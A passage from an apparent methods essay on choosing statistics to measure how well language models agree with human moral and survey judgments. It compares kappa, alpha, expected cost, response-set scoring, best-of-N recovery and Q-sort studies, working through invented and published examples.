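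This position implies that a study should calculate a distance on each item from repeated answers and use entropy correlation as a check. The study also has to name the population. A model can match a whole population while reversing the views of the groups within it, as with the swapped parties in simulated surveys. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore treats the population and its groups as separate targets.

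Critics reply that a count of opinions can't show what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes this case against Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments. It recalls a contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to an ox's true weight. The crowd did well because the ox had a weight anyone could check, but moral questions have no such check. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, answers that reporting common opinion, like publishing a survey, does not endorse it. It accepts that treating the dominant view as binding would need further argument.

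A model that reproduces the spread of opinion in a population also reproduces its hateful views. If one person in ten holds such a view, the model expresses it in one answer in ten. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but someone then has to decide which answers are reasonable. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether hateful or authoritarian positions should count as part of human diversity, and concludes that no way of weighting voices is neutral.

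The strongest objection to matching the spread of human answers when a model gives advice is that each user normally sees only one reply. Someone who asks F whether a contested act is wrong gets the minority view four times in ten, and a friend who asks the same question may get the opposite answer. Neither learns that people disagree, because the spread is visible only when researchers tally many replies. Matching the spread is therefore the right target for a model that simulates a survey, but a poor one for a model that gives advice.

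If a model should instead give the best-supported answer, the natural statistic is accuracy or kappa against a reference based on reasons rather than votes. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used lists of considerations that philosophers had written for moral dilemmas. Lists written by leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, whereas the models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. Coverage is a weak test, though, because naming the relevant considerations is easier than weighing them. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 86%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. This approach also shifts the disagreement from the answers to the choice of experts.

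A model can avoid choosing a side by setting out the main views in a single reply, which Sorensen and colleagues call *Overton pluralism*. None of the agreement statistics measures this. To measure it, the researcher needs to list the views people hold, then count how many of them the reply includes and how many it adds that nobody supports. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested replies of this kind on 100 people. Participants rated them 0.35 points higher than ordinary replies on a seven-point scale for reflecting several perspectives, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

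An evaluation should report two refusal rates, one for contested items and one for clear items. A model that answered the 70 unanimous scenarios correctly and declined to give a verdict on the other 30 would have an accuracy of 0.70 if refusals counted as errors and 1.00 if they were left out. Its refusal rates of 100% on contested scenarios and 0% on unanimous ones would show what neither accuracy figure does, that it declined exactly where people disagree.

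## How the statistic changes the ranking of models

Each of the four invented models ranks first on at least one of the seven statistics below, although each model's labels are the same in every row.

| Statistic | A | B | C | D | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.06 | B, A, C, D |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.57 | 0.48 | −0.41 | B, C, A, D |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.11 | 0.56 | 0.45 | −0.87 | B, C, A, D |
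| Mean total variation (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.87 | B, C, A, D |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.85 | C, B, A, D |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −0.88 | A, B, C, D |
| Cramér's V | undefined | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.82 | D, B, C |

### What each statistic rewards

D leads on V because V rewards labels that predict the majority's, even if they predict them backwards. Every other statistic puts D last.

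A's tiny lead on AC1 (0.756 to B's 0.748) comes from its one-sided labels, for which AC1 assumes less chance agreement.

A beats C only on accuracy and AC1. Kappa and alpha remove the credit A gets for never using "wrong", and total variation gives C credit for the minority votes on contested scenarios.

B and C differ in the kind of error they make. A miss is a scenario that the majority labels wrong and the model doesn't, and a false accusation is the reverse. B has 4 misses and 12 false accusations, while C has no misses and 24 false accusations. Under J, one miss counts as much as four false accusations, because the majority labels only 20 of the 100 scenarios wrong. C therefore ranks above B under J, since avoiding four misses outweighs making 12 more false accusations. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it ranks B higher, with 16 errors to C's 24.

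An analyst can work out which model is best at any rate of exchange by adding up the cost of each model's errors.

| One miss is as bad as | Best model |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.75 false accusations | A |
| Between 0.75 and 3 false accusations | B |
| More than 3 false accusations | C |

Accuracy gives a miss the same weight as a false accusation. With J, the weight of a miss depends on the ratio of acceptable to wrong scenarios in the data, so one miss counts as much as 4 false accusations in this example and would count as much as 19 if only 5% of the scenarios were wrong. A researcher who can say how much worse a miss is than a false accusation doesn't need either statistic to choose a model, because they can weight the errors accordingly and pick the model with the lowest total.

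### Forced choices and response sets

The ranking can also depend on how people gave their labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the choice of an LLM judge. It is the latest version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.

Most studies use *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick exactly one label. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater ticks every label that could reasonably apply.

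A 6 to 4 forced-choice vote on one of the invented scenarios can arise in different ways. In one case, six people are sure that the act is wrong and four are sure that it isn't. In another, four are sure that it is wrong, two are sure that it isn't, and four find both labels defensible and divide evenly when they have to choose. With response sets, the first case gives six ticks for "wrong" and four for "not wrong", and the second gives eight and six.

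Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover response sets from forced choices only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that its options cover every opinion a rater might hold. To fully specify a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

The researcher also has to combine the raters' answers. *Hard aggregation* turns them into a verdict on each label, while *soft aggregation* keeps the share of raters who gave each answer. In the second case above, the four possible combinations give four different references for the same scenario.

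| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Wrong" | 60% "wrong", 40% "not wrong" |
| Response sets | Both labels, if at least half of the raters must tick a label | 80% accept "wrong", 60% accept "not wrong" |

Accuracy against the majority label uses hard forced choices, and the distributional distances use soft ones. Guerdan and colleagues recommend soft response sets, which they score by mean squared error. For each item, this adds up the squared gaps between people's share and the judge's share for each label, and the totals are then averaged over items.

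They object to forced choice because people and judges may break ties in different ways. The table below adapts an example from the paper's appendix, in which people and two judges rate one comment. Each judge's percentages summarize its repeated answers.

| | People | Judge W | Judge Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 50% | 50% | 60% |
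| Both are reasonable | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Label chosen when both are reasonable | "Not toxic" | "Toxic" | "Toxic" |
| Forced choices for "toxic" | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Response sets that include "toxic" | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Response sets that include "not toxic" | 60% | 60% | 100% |

W's response sets match people's exactly, but any distance based on forced choices prefers Z. Z never treats "toxic" as the only reasonable label, and its forced choices match people's only because two differences cancel out. (The paper prints 60% for Z's last entry. The correct figure is 100%, which strengthens the example.)

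### Why two statistics can always disagree

Guerdan and colleagues also prove a general result about statistics that score each judge on every item and then average the scores. Two such statistics are *monotone transformations* of each other if they always put judges in the same order on a single item. If they are not, there is some set of items on which they rank two judges in opposite orders.

If the two statistics can rank judges Z and W in opposite orders on a single item, they can also do so on a whole test set. The set could consist entirely of copies of that item. Each judge's average over the set would then equal its score on the item, so the two statistics would still rank the judges in opposite orders.

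For example, suppose people's answers to a three-option item split 60%, 30% and 10%, Z's split 80%, 10% and 10%, and W's split 40%, 50% and 10%. Z wins on hard aggregation because its most common answer matches people's and W's does not. But KL divergence from human to judge is lower for W (0.09 nats) than for Z (0.16 nats), so W wins on that measure. The paper's own version gives W 50%, 40% and 10%, which doesn't work because W's most common answer then also matches people's.

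A test set made of identical items is artificial, so the theorem shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one happens. It also doesn't cover kappa or alpha, which are calculated from the whole table of labels rather than by averaging over items.

Two statistics can also rank models differently when one is a monotone transformation of the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root always give the same ranking on a single item, but they gave different rankings of models E and F when averaged over 100 scenarios.

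### How often forced choice picks the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges on 100 items by adding random noise to people's response sets, and varied how people and judges broke ties. They used each statistic to choose a judge, then checked how well that judge could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate what share of outputs had a given property.

All the statistics led to similar choices when the task was fully specified, or when people and judges broke ties in the same direction. When they broke ties in opposite directions, choosing by accuracy or another hard statistic led to clearly worse judges. Several judges could also share the top score on a hard statistic while differing on the practical tasks. With a fully specified task, one rating per item led to as good a choice as three ratings per item on an underspecified task.

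Careless errors by raters did less damage than tie-breaking. This result has limited generality because the simulation gave errors only to people, and the judges' noise was unrelated to those errors. The simulation also favours the recommended statistic, mean squared error on response sets, because it defined success at both tasks through response sets.

The researchers then tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 real rating tasks, such as deciding whether a summary was fluent or a comment toxic. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, all now several generations old, so their individual scores are little help in choosing a judge today. Each judge rated each item ten times with forced choice and ten times with response sets.

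The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume a value for β, the chance that a rater who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They measured β in the judges and tried the same range of values for the human raters. β varied widely among the judges, from 0.10 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries.

Choosing a judge by the wrong statistic could increase error substantially, even with β set to 0 for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent, but choosing by KL divergence from judge to human would have selected GPT-3.5 Turbo and added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share.

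### The Civil Comments result

In the paper's results for Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models on forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were about 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

An earlier version of the paper gives figures for a range of β values, using 200 comments on which raters disagreed. The table shows the judge chosen using each statistic and how consistently that judge's decisions matched people's.

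| Statistic | Judge it picked | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Cohen's kappa | Mistral Large | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| KL from human to judge | Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Accuracy picked the best judge when β, the share of people answering "not toxic" who would also have accepted "toxic", was 0.2 or less. KL divergence picked the best one when β was 0.3 or more. The main result therefore holds only if β is at least about 0.25, but nobody asked these people whether they would also have accepted "toxic".

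In the bottom row, Mistral Small's consistency rises from 0.06 to 1.00 as β increases. Raising β can only change people's decisions from "allow" to "filter out", and it doesn't affect the judge's decisions. At least 94% of people's decisions must therefore have switched, and Mistral Small must have filtered out every one of those comments. A program that filtered out everything would have scored at least 0.94 in the last column. Mistral Small looks like the best judge at high β because the assumption makes nearly every comment toxic enough to remove, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it can tell one comment from another.

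The study is good evidence that an unmeasured habit of the raters can determine which judge ranks first, but weaker evidence that forced choice gave the wrong result on these comments.

The researchers first recommend specifying the task fully, which avoids the problem and takes almost no extra effort. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking for response sets. For existing data, they suggest asking both kinds of question about a small number of items and using the answers to estimate β. In their tests, 100 or 200 paired answers (the paper gives both figures) worked almost as well as knowing β exactly, though they simulated the paired answers too.

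If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest KL divergence from human to judge. It was the best forced-choice statistic in the main experiments, although an appendix caption gives the direction as judge to human. The human-to-judge direction tends to favour judges whose answers vary. None of the 11 tasks asked for a moral judgment, and toxicity was the closest.

### Three measures on the same survey answers

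Libovický compared three measures on World Values Survey questions and found that they often favoured different models. He tested four small open models, all now old: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered in English, German or Czech, and either gave only a score or reasoned before giving one.

The first measure is the mean squared difference. It puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average and the national average on each question, and averages the squares. The second is the KL divergence between the model's answer distribution and the national one.

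Both statistics treat each question separately, so a model can score well while combining opinions in ways that people don't. Suppose half of a population supports two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin matches the public perfectly on each policy, but half of its simulated respondents support one policy and oppose the other, which no one in the population does.

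Libovický introduced the *self-correlation distance* to catch this. In each conversation, the model answers all 143 questions and counts as one respondent. Libovický then calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across the model's conversations, which gives two tables. The self-correlation distance is the Frobenius distance between these tables, calculated by squaring the difference in each cell, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

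These are the results for the United States. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives one fixed set of answers and no correlations.

| Model and prompt | Squared difference, greedy | Squared difference, sampled | KL, sampled | Self-correlation distance, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, score only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
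| Mistral, score only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.188 | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, score only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen, score only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Changing from greedy decoding to sampling reorders the models. With score-only prompts, Qwen is closest to Americans under greedy decoding and furthest from them under sampling. With reasoning, Mistral rises from third place to first. Sampling lowers the squared difference in all eight setups. It also lowers KL divergence in seven of them, although the paper's text describes the sampled values as higher.

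Greedy decoding is a poor basis for comparing distributions. It puts all of the model's answers to a question on one option, and the resulting KL values all fell between 1.60 and 1.95, which barely separates the models. A greedy answer is also often unlike what a user would see, because even the most probable text can have a low probability.

The choice of measure matters under sampling too. With reasoning, EuroLLM has the worst squared difference of the four models but the second-best KL divergence. Over all the languages and countries, the two measures have a Spearman correlation of 0.717 and a Pearson correlation of 0.465. Spearman's is more relevant to rankings because it uses only the order of the scores. A value of 0.717 means that the two measures agree on which of two setups is closer to people very roughly three times in four.

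### What the self-correlation distance adds

Mistral with reasoning and sampling scores best on both of the usual measures. Its squared difference of 0.022 is within the range Libovický found between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024), and its KL divergence of 0.26 is just above the range for those countries (0.07 to 0.22). But its self-correlation distance is 1.62, well above the 0.64 to 0.95 found between pairs of countries. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, as if each simulated respondent followed a fixed set of principles more rigidly than real people do.

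Libovický calls it a paradox that setups with the best surface scores often have the worst structure. The correlation of −0.389 between squared difference and self-correlation distance over all countries and languages supports this, but the American results don't. All eight American setups fell outside the human range, so falling outside it doesn't distinguish Mistral's best setup from the others. Mistral with score-only prompts had the most human structure and also the second-best squared difference. The correlation between the two measures across the American setups is about +0.33, but eight cases are too few to show a pattern in either direction.

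Sampling noise may account for some of the gap between models and people. A correlation estimated from 50 conversations typically misses its true value by about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for one estimated from the 2,596 American respondents. These errors add up over thousands of pairs of questions, so even a model that imitated Americans perfectly would be some distance from them, and fewer conversations would increase that distance. Libovický recommends dozens of samples, which is enough for an average but few for a table of correlations. A fairer baseline would compare the full human sample with as many randomly chosen people as there are conversations.

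The self-correlation distance is still worth reporting for models that simulate survey respondents, since a researcher might use the simulated answers to study which opinions tend to occur together. It matters much less for a model that gives advice, because separate conversations with the same model don't have to resemble separate people.

### When the ranking holds

With two labels, accuracy, kappa, alpha, AC1 and J all rank one model above another if it has fewer misses and no more false accusations, or fewer false accusations and no more misses. They can disagree only when one model has more misses and the other has more false accusations. V may rank the models differently because it ignores the direction of the association, and total variation may do so because it also depends on how people voted on the items the model got wrong.

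B and C have fewer misses and fewer false accusations than D, so they rank above it whichever error matters more. A has two more misses than D but no false accusations, compared with D's 76, so D would be better than A only if one miss were worse than 38 false accusations. Almost any reasonable statistic would therefore rank D last, but A, B and C are close enough that the choice of statistic can change their order.

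Balanced labels also help. Suppose the four models kept the same error rates on 200 scenarios, half of which the majority called wrong.

| Statistic | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.85 |
| Alpha | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.85 |
| AC1 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | −0.85 |

The models now rank C, B, A, D on all five statistics. When the majority uses both labels equally often, kappa and J both equal twice the accuracy minus 1, so accuracy, kappa and J always give the same ranking. Alpha and AC1 can still give a different one when models differ greatly in strictness. C has replaced B at the top of most rows, so balancing a test set can make the statistics agree by changing which model ranks first. That agreement is a good reason to balance the labels only if misses and false accusations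 are about equally bad at equal rates.

Most of the statistics also agree when consensus is high. On the 70 unanimous scenarios alone, accuracy, kappa, alpha, AC1, J and total variation all rank the models B, C, A, D. Total variation must give the same ranking as accuracy here, because there are no minority votes for it to count. V is still misleading, since it gives both B and D a perfect 1. D gets that score because it reverses every unanimous verdict.

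In some real studies, the choice of statistic made little difference. On a task from Guerdan and colleagues that involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest kappa also best estimated how often the answer was yes. In Collot and colleagues' simulation, balanced accuracy led to the best judge in 75% of cases and plain accuracy in 68%, so both must have led to it in at least 43%. Libovický's squared difference and KL divergence put Mistral's results in almost the same order (Spearman 0.925) but agreed much less about Llama's (0.389). Two statistics that agree on one model may therefore disagree on another, even with the same questions and people.

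## What a high agreement score can hide

Switching from Cramér's V to kappa exposes model D, which reverses most of people's verdicts. Other failures stay hidden with any agreement statistic, because the information needed to detect them is missing from the labels or lost in the average.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues collected reasons as well as verdicts for their 500 scenarios from ETHICS. For the 300 scenarios about everyday morality, duties and justice, the three human raters and seven models chose reasons from the same lists. For the other 200, they gave short reasons in their own words, and the researchers left these free-form reasons out when comparing reasons.

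The three leading models matched the majority label less often than a single person does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 88.9% of scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%, while one person matches it about 94% of the time. The 94% follows from the rate at which two people matched each other, 88.1%, given three raters and two labels. It is a fairer comparison than the 88.1% itself, which makes the models' verdicts look much like people's.

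The models' published kappas are also too high. They range from 0.849 to 0.857 for the three leading models, compared with 0.755 among people. But with two labels per scenario, agreement of 88.9% can't give a kappa above about 0.78. The models' kappas imply chance agreement of about 22%, when two fairly balanced labels would give about 50%. This is probably because the calculation pooled the differently named labels from the five kinds of moral judgment.

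For everyday morality, a rater who called an act wrong also ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, honesty or keeping promises. The study measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of principles both raters ticked divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. If one rater ticks avoiding harm and respect and another ticks avoiding harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. In the scenarios about duties, raters judged whether an excuse for not doing something was reasonable, and said why.

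| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties, principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Duties, main reason (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice, main reason (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The gap between 0.350 and 0.420 is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title, *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. People share fewer than half of their principles with each other (0.420), and models reach 83% of that level (0.350). The model score pools all seven models, including weaker ones, and comes from at most 100 scenarios, with no confidence interval. It also appears to include scenarios on which the person and the model gave different verdicts, which may explain part of the gap.

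The direction of the differences is better evidence. On duties, models and people favored different reasons, but if models differed from people only as people differ from each other, both would use each reason about equally often overall. People most often said the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the leading models most often said something was morally wrong (57.0%). In one scenario, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

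Gemini's verdicts matched the majority almost as often as Claude's did, but its reasons were considerably further from people's. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that high agreement doesn't guarantee shared reasons. It is weaker evidence of how unusual the models' reasons are, because all five people came from a broadly Central European background and another panel might also have used the categories differently.

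*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models draw on a narrower set of values than people do. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but their weights differed. Autonomy, for example, made up 22.3% of the values in models' explanations and 5.5% of those in people's. Some narrowness is to be expected, since the models' explanations came from ten models and the people's came from a large online forum.

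Machidon and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be what caused its verdict. Comparing stated reasons therefore shows only whether a model explains its verdicts as people do. Researchers can test causes by changing the scenario. If a broken promise caused the model to judge an act wrong, removing the promise should make that verdict less likely.

### Errors with unequal costs

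Accuracy and the observed agreement used in unweighted kappa give equal weight to calling a harmful act acceptable and calling a harmless act wrong. Judges often make one of these errors far more than the other. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that LLM judges reproduced human labels fairly consistently, but Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another. These ratios also depend on how many of the replies were violations.

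*Expected cost* gives each kind of error its own weight. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks and notes that one minus accuracy and one minus balanced accuracy are special cases of it.

A raw cost is hard to interpret, so *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides it by the cost of the best strategy that ignores the items and always gives the same answer. If one miss is as bad as w false accusations, then

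normalized cost = (w × misses + false accusations) ÷ the smaller of (w × "wrong" items) and ("not wrong" items)

A score of 0 is perfect. A score above 1 means the model does more damage than a program that always gives the same answer.

Suppose a miss counts w times as much as a false accusation. On the 100 invented scenarios, 20 of them wrong and 80 not wrong, model B's 4 misses and 12 false accusations give a weighted error total of 4w + 12, while model C's 24 false accusations give a total of 24 whatever the value of w.

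| One miss is as bad as | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false accusation | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 false accusations | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 false accusations | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 false accusations | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 10 false accusations | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 false accusations | 1.15 | 0.30 |

C overtakes B when a miss counts as much as 3 false accusations, as it did with unnormalized costs, but the normalized score also shows when neither model, or only one, is worth using. B beats both constant answers when a miss counts as much as 0.75 to 17 false accusations, and C does so at any value above 1.2. B would therefore be a bad choice for a filter that must almost never let harm through, and C would be a bad choice for a tool that accuses people of wrongdoing.

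If researchers use one weight per kind of error, they still count every miss the same, whether the model overlooks cruelty or rudeness. They can instead weight each item separately, for example by counting errors on unanimous scenarios double. Four of C's false accusations concern acts that all ten people accept, whereas B makes no errors on unanimous scenarios. If a miss counts as much as four false accusations, doubling the errors on unanimous scenarios makes C lose its lead and tie with B.

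As with weighted kappa, researchers should set the weights in advance. If the people affected disagree about the weights, a table like the one above is more informative than a single score.

### Averages that hide groups

If a group makes up 5% of a sample, a model's agreement with it can fall by 20 percentage points while overall agreement falls by only one. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, looked for such differences between groups by comparing ten commercial models with 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions covered topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values.

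Each model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. For one person and one question,

score = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of options)

The average score over all respondents ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, depending on the model. The table shows the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models. The group named first was closer to the models.

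| Groups | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and the group of Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a five-point question, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is a little under half a step, which is more than half the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models.

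Some of these gaps could come from how people use answer scales. A model that stays near the middle is closer to people who avoid extreme answers, whatever their opinions. Wightman and colleagues tested this with an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Its scores differed between groups, but those differences didn't explain the main results.

The midpoint problem is more serious for the overall scores. According to the paper, the two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to answer near the midpoint, although the appendix names Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7. A model can therefore get a high average partly by giving answers near the midpoint.

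When the researchers resampled the models' repeated answers, the overall scores changed considerably but the gaps between groups stayed stable. They conclude that a model's score for a population means little on its own, and that the differences between groups are more dependable.

The gaps between countries also remained after each country's sample was reweighted to have a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. Even so, group averages leave out most of the variation between individuals. Country and 15 personal characteristics together explained 28% to 43% of that variation, depending on the model.

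Some gap is unavoidable, because a model that gives one answer per question can't match everyone when people disagree. These results are troubling because most of the models lean the same way, towards richer, better educated and less religious respondents. Someone whose views one model represents poorly would therefore gain little by switching to another. Age was an exception, with some models closer to younger people and others closer to older people.

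The study may understate the gaps. It dropped eight questions that at least one model refused every time, and most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions. The researchers also asked the models only in English.

A report should give the model's agreement score for each group and the number of people that score is based on. It should also use the same statistic to measure agreement between pairs of people within each group, because a divided group will be further from any single answer.

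### Choosing among replies to one prompt

A judge can agree well with people across a data set and still be useless for choosing the best of several replies to the same prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are hostile, and people label as harmful 80% of the replies to hostile prompts and none of the replies to the other prompts. A judge that flags every reply to a hostile prompt has an accuracy of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.80. But if a developer uses it to pick the safest of four replies to a hostile prompt, it flags all four, so the pick is random.

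*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate replies, which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The study checked these scores against an existing quality score for each reply, so it concerns general quality and not values in particular.

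The main measure was *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

The judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 across all replies, which many teams would accept, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

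Quality varied mostly between prompts, so the judge could achieve a moderate correlation by recognizing which prompts tended to get good replies. That doesn't help it choose between replies to the same prompt. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, which left 67% of pairs tied.

When the judge had only two replies to choose from, asking it to compare them directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad reply that was easy to reject. With four replies and a full set of direct comparisons, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

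GPT-5 reached 79.8% in that small trial, where it scored replies one at a time, but only 21.0% in the main test. Recovery on one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to recovery on another.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all replies | Correlation, same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
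| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation over all replies ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the same-prompt correlation swaps two of them. The overall correlation was a good guide to which judge was best, but it didn't show how much each judge would improve the choice.

Comparing correlations from different data sets is riskier. Adding deliberately bad replies to the main test raised the GPT-5 judge's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at separating similar replies. Developers who plan to use a judge to choose between replies should measure recovery and the rate of ties on the kind of replies it will compare.

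### Ranking values against each other

Most moral benchmarks ask about one statement or scenario at a time, so they can miss differences in how people and models prioritize values. For example, people and a model may all endorse both honesty and kindness, but choose differently when an honest answer would hurt someone. The self-correlation distance is based on which opinions tend to occur together, so it doesn't show which value takes priority when two conflict.

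A *Q-sort* makes raters rank statements against each other. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 140 moral statements on matters such as keeping promises, protecting children and respecting traditions. Thirty-five people sorted them into nine columns, from −4 to +4. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in each end column. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures.

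The researchers derived three typical viewpoints from people's sorts. They correlated each model's average ordering with the viewpoint it resembled most. The median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332, so no model's ordering was very close to any of the three. Rating the statements separately could easily have hidden this difference, because most of them are principles that people and models would readily endorse.

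The study's main scores compare maps of the statements. Two statements are close together on the human map if they have similar positions in all three viewpoints. A model's map is based on how the statements' positions vary across its ten sorts. The researchers rotated the human map to fit the model's as closely as possible, then calculated a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. At a temperature of 0, scores ranged from 0.047 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.372 for GPT-5.1.

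These scores are hard to interpret because the human map reflects differences between people, while a model's map reflects differences between runs of the same model. Two Qwen models produced the same sort every time, so they had no differences to map and received no score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as consistent and scored 0.065, while the much less consistent GPT-5.1 had the highest score. The correlations between average orderings test more directly whether models and people have the same priorities.

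Even those correlations depend on the wording of the task. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average orderings under the different wordings was only 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7. If a model's priorities change this much with the wording, we can't say it has one stable ordering to compare with people's.

The human reference also has a problem. Participants were told to judge how much each statement was worth prioritizing, but the column labels ran from "extremely important" to "extremely unacceptable". Each participant had to put eight statements in the "extremely unacceptable" column, although few of the 140 express an unacceptable principle.

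In the most common viewpoint, which represents 22 of the 35 people, that column surprisingly includes the statement that a society which tolerates high levels of homelessness and hunger is failing morally. In another viewpoint, it includes the statement that people shouldn't destroy others' property out of anger. Some people may have been condemning the conduct a statement describes rather than rejecting its principle. If so, a model that understood the task correctly would match people's answers less closely.

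A repeat of the study should label the bottom column "least important" and test several wordings. It should also report how closely each person's ordering matches the nearest viewpoint derived from the other 34 people. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a correlation of 0.332 is unusually low or typical for one person.

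## Testing and reporting the chosen statistic

Researchers can catch most misleading agreement scores before publication by following five steps in order. They commit to one statistic, test it on dummy models with known faults, use it to score people, add uncertainty intervals to the scores, and publish the counts behind them.

### Committing to one statistic

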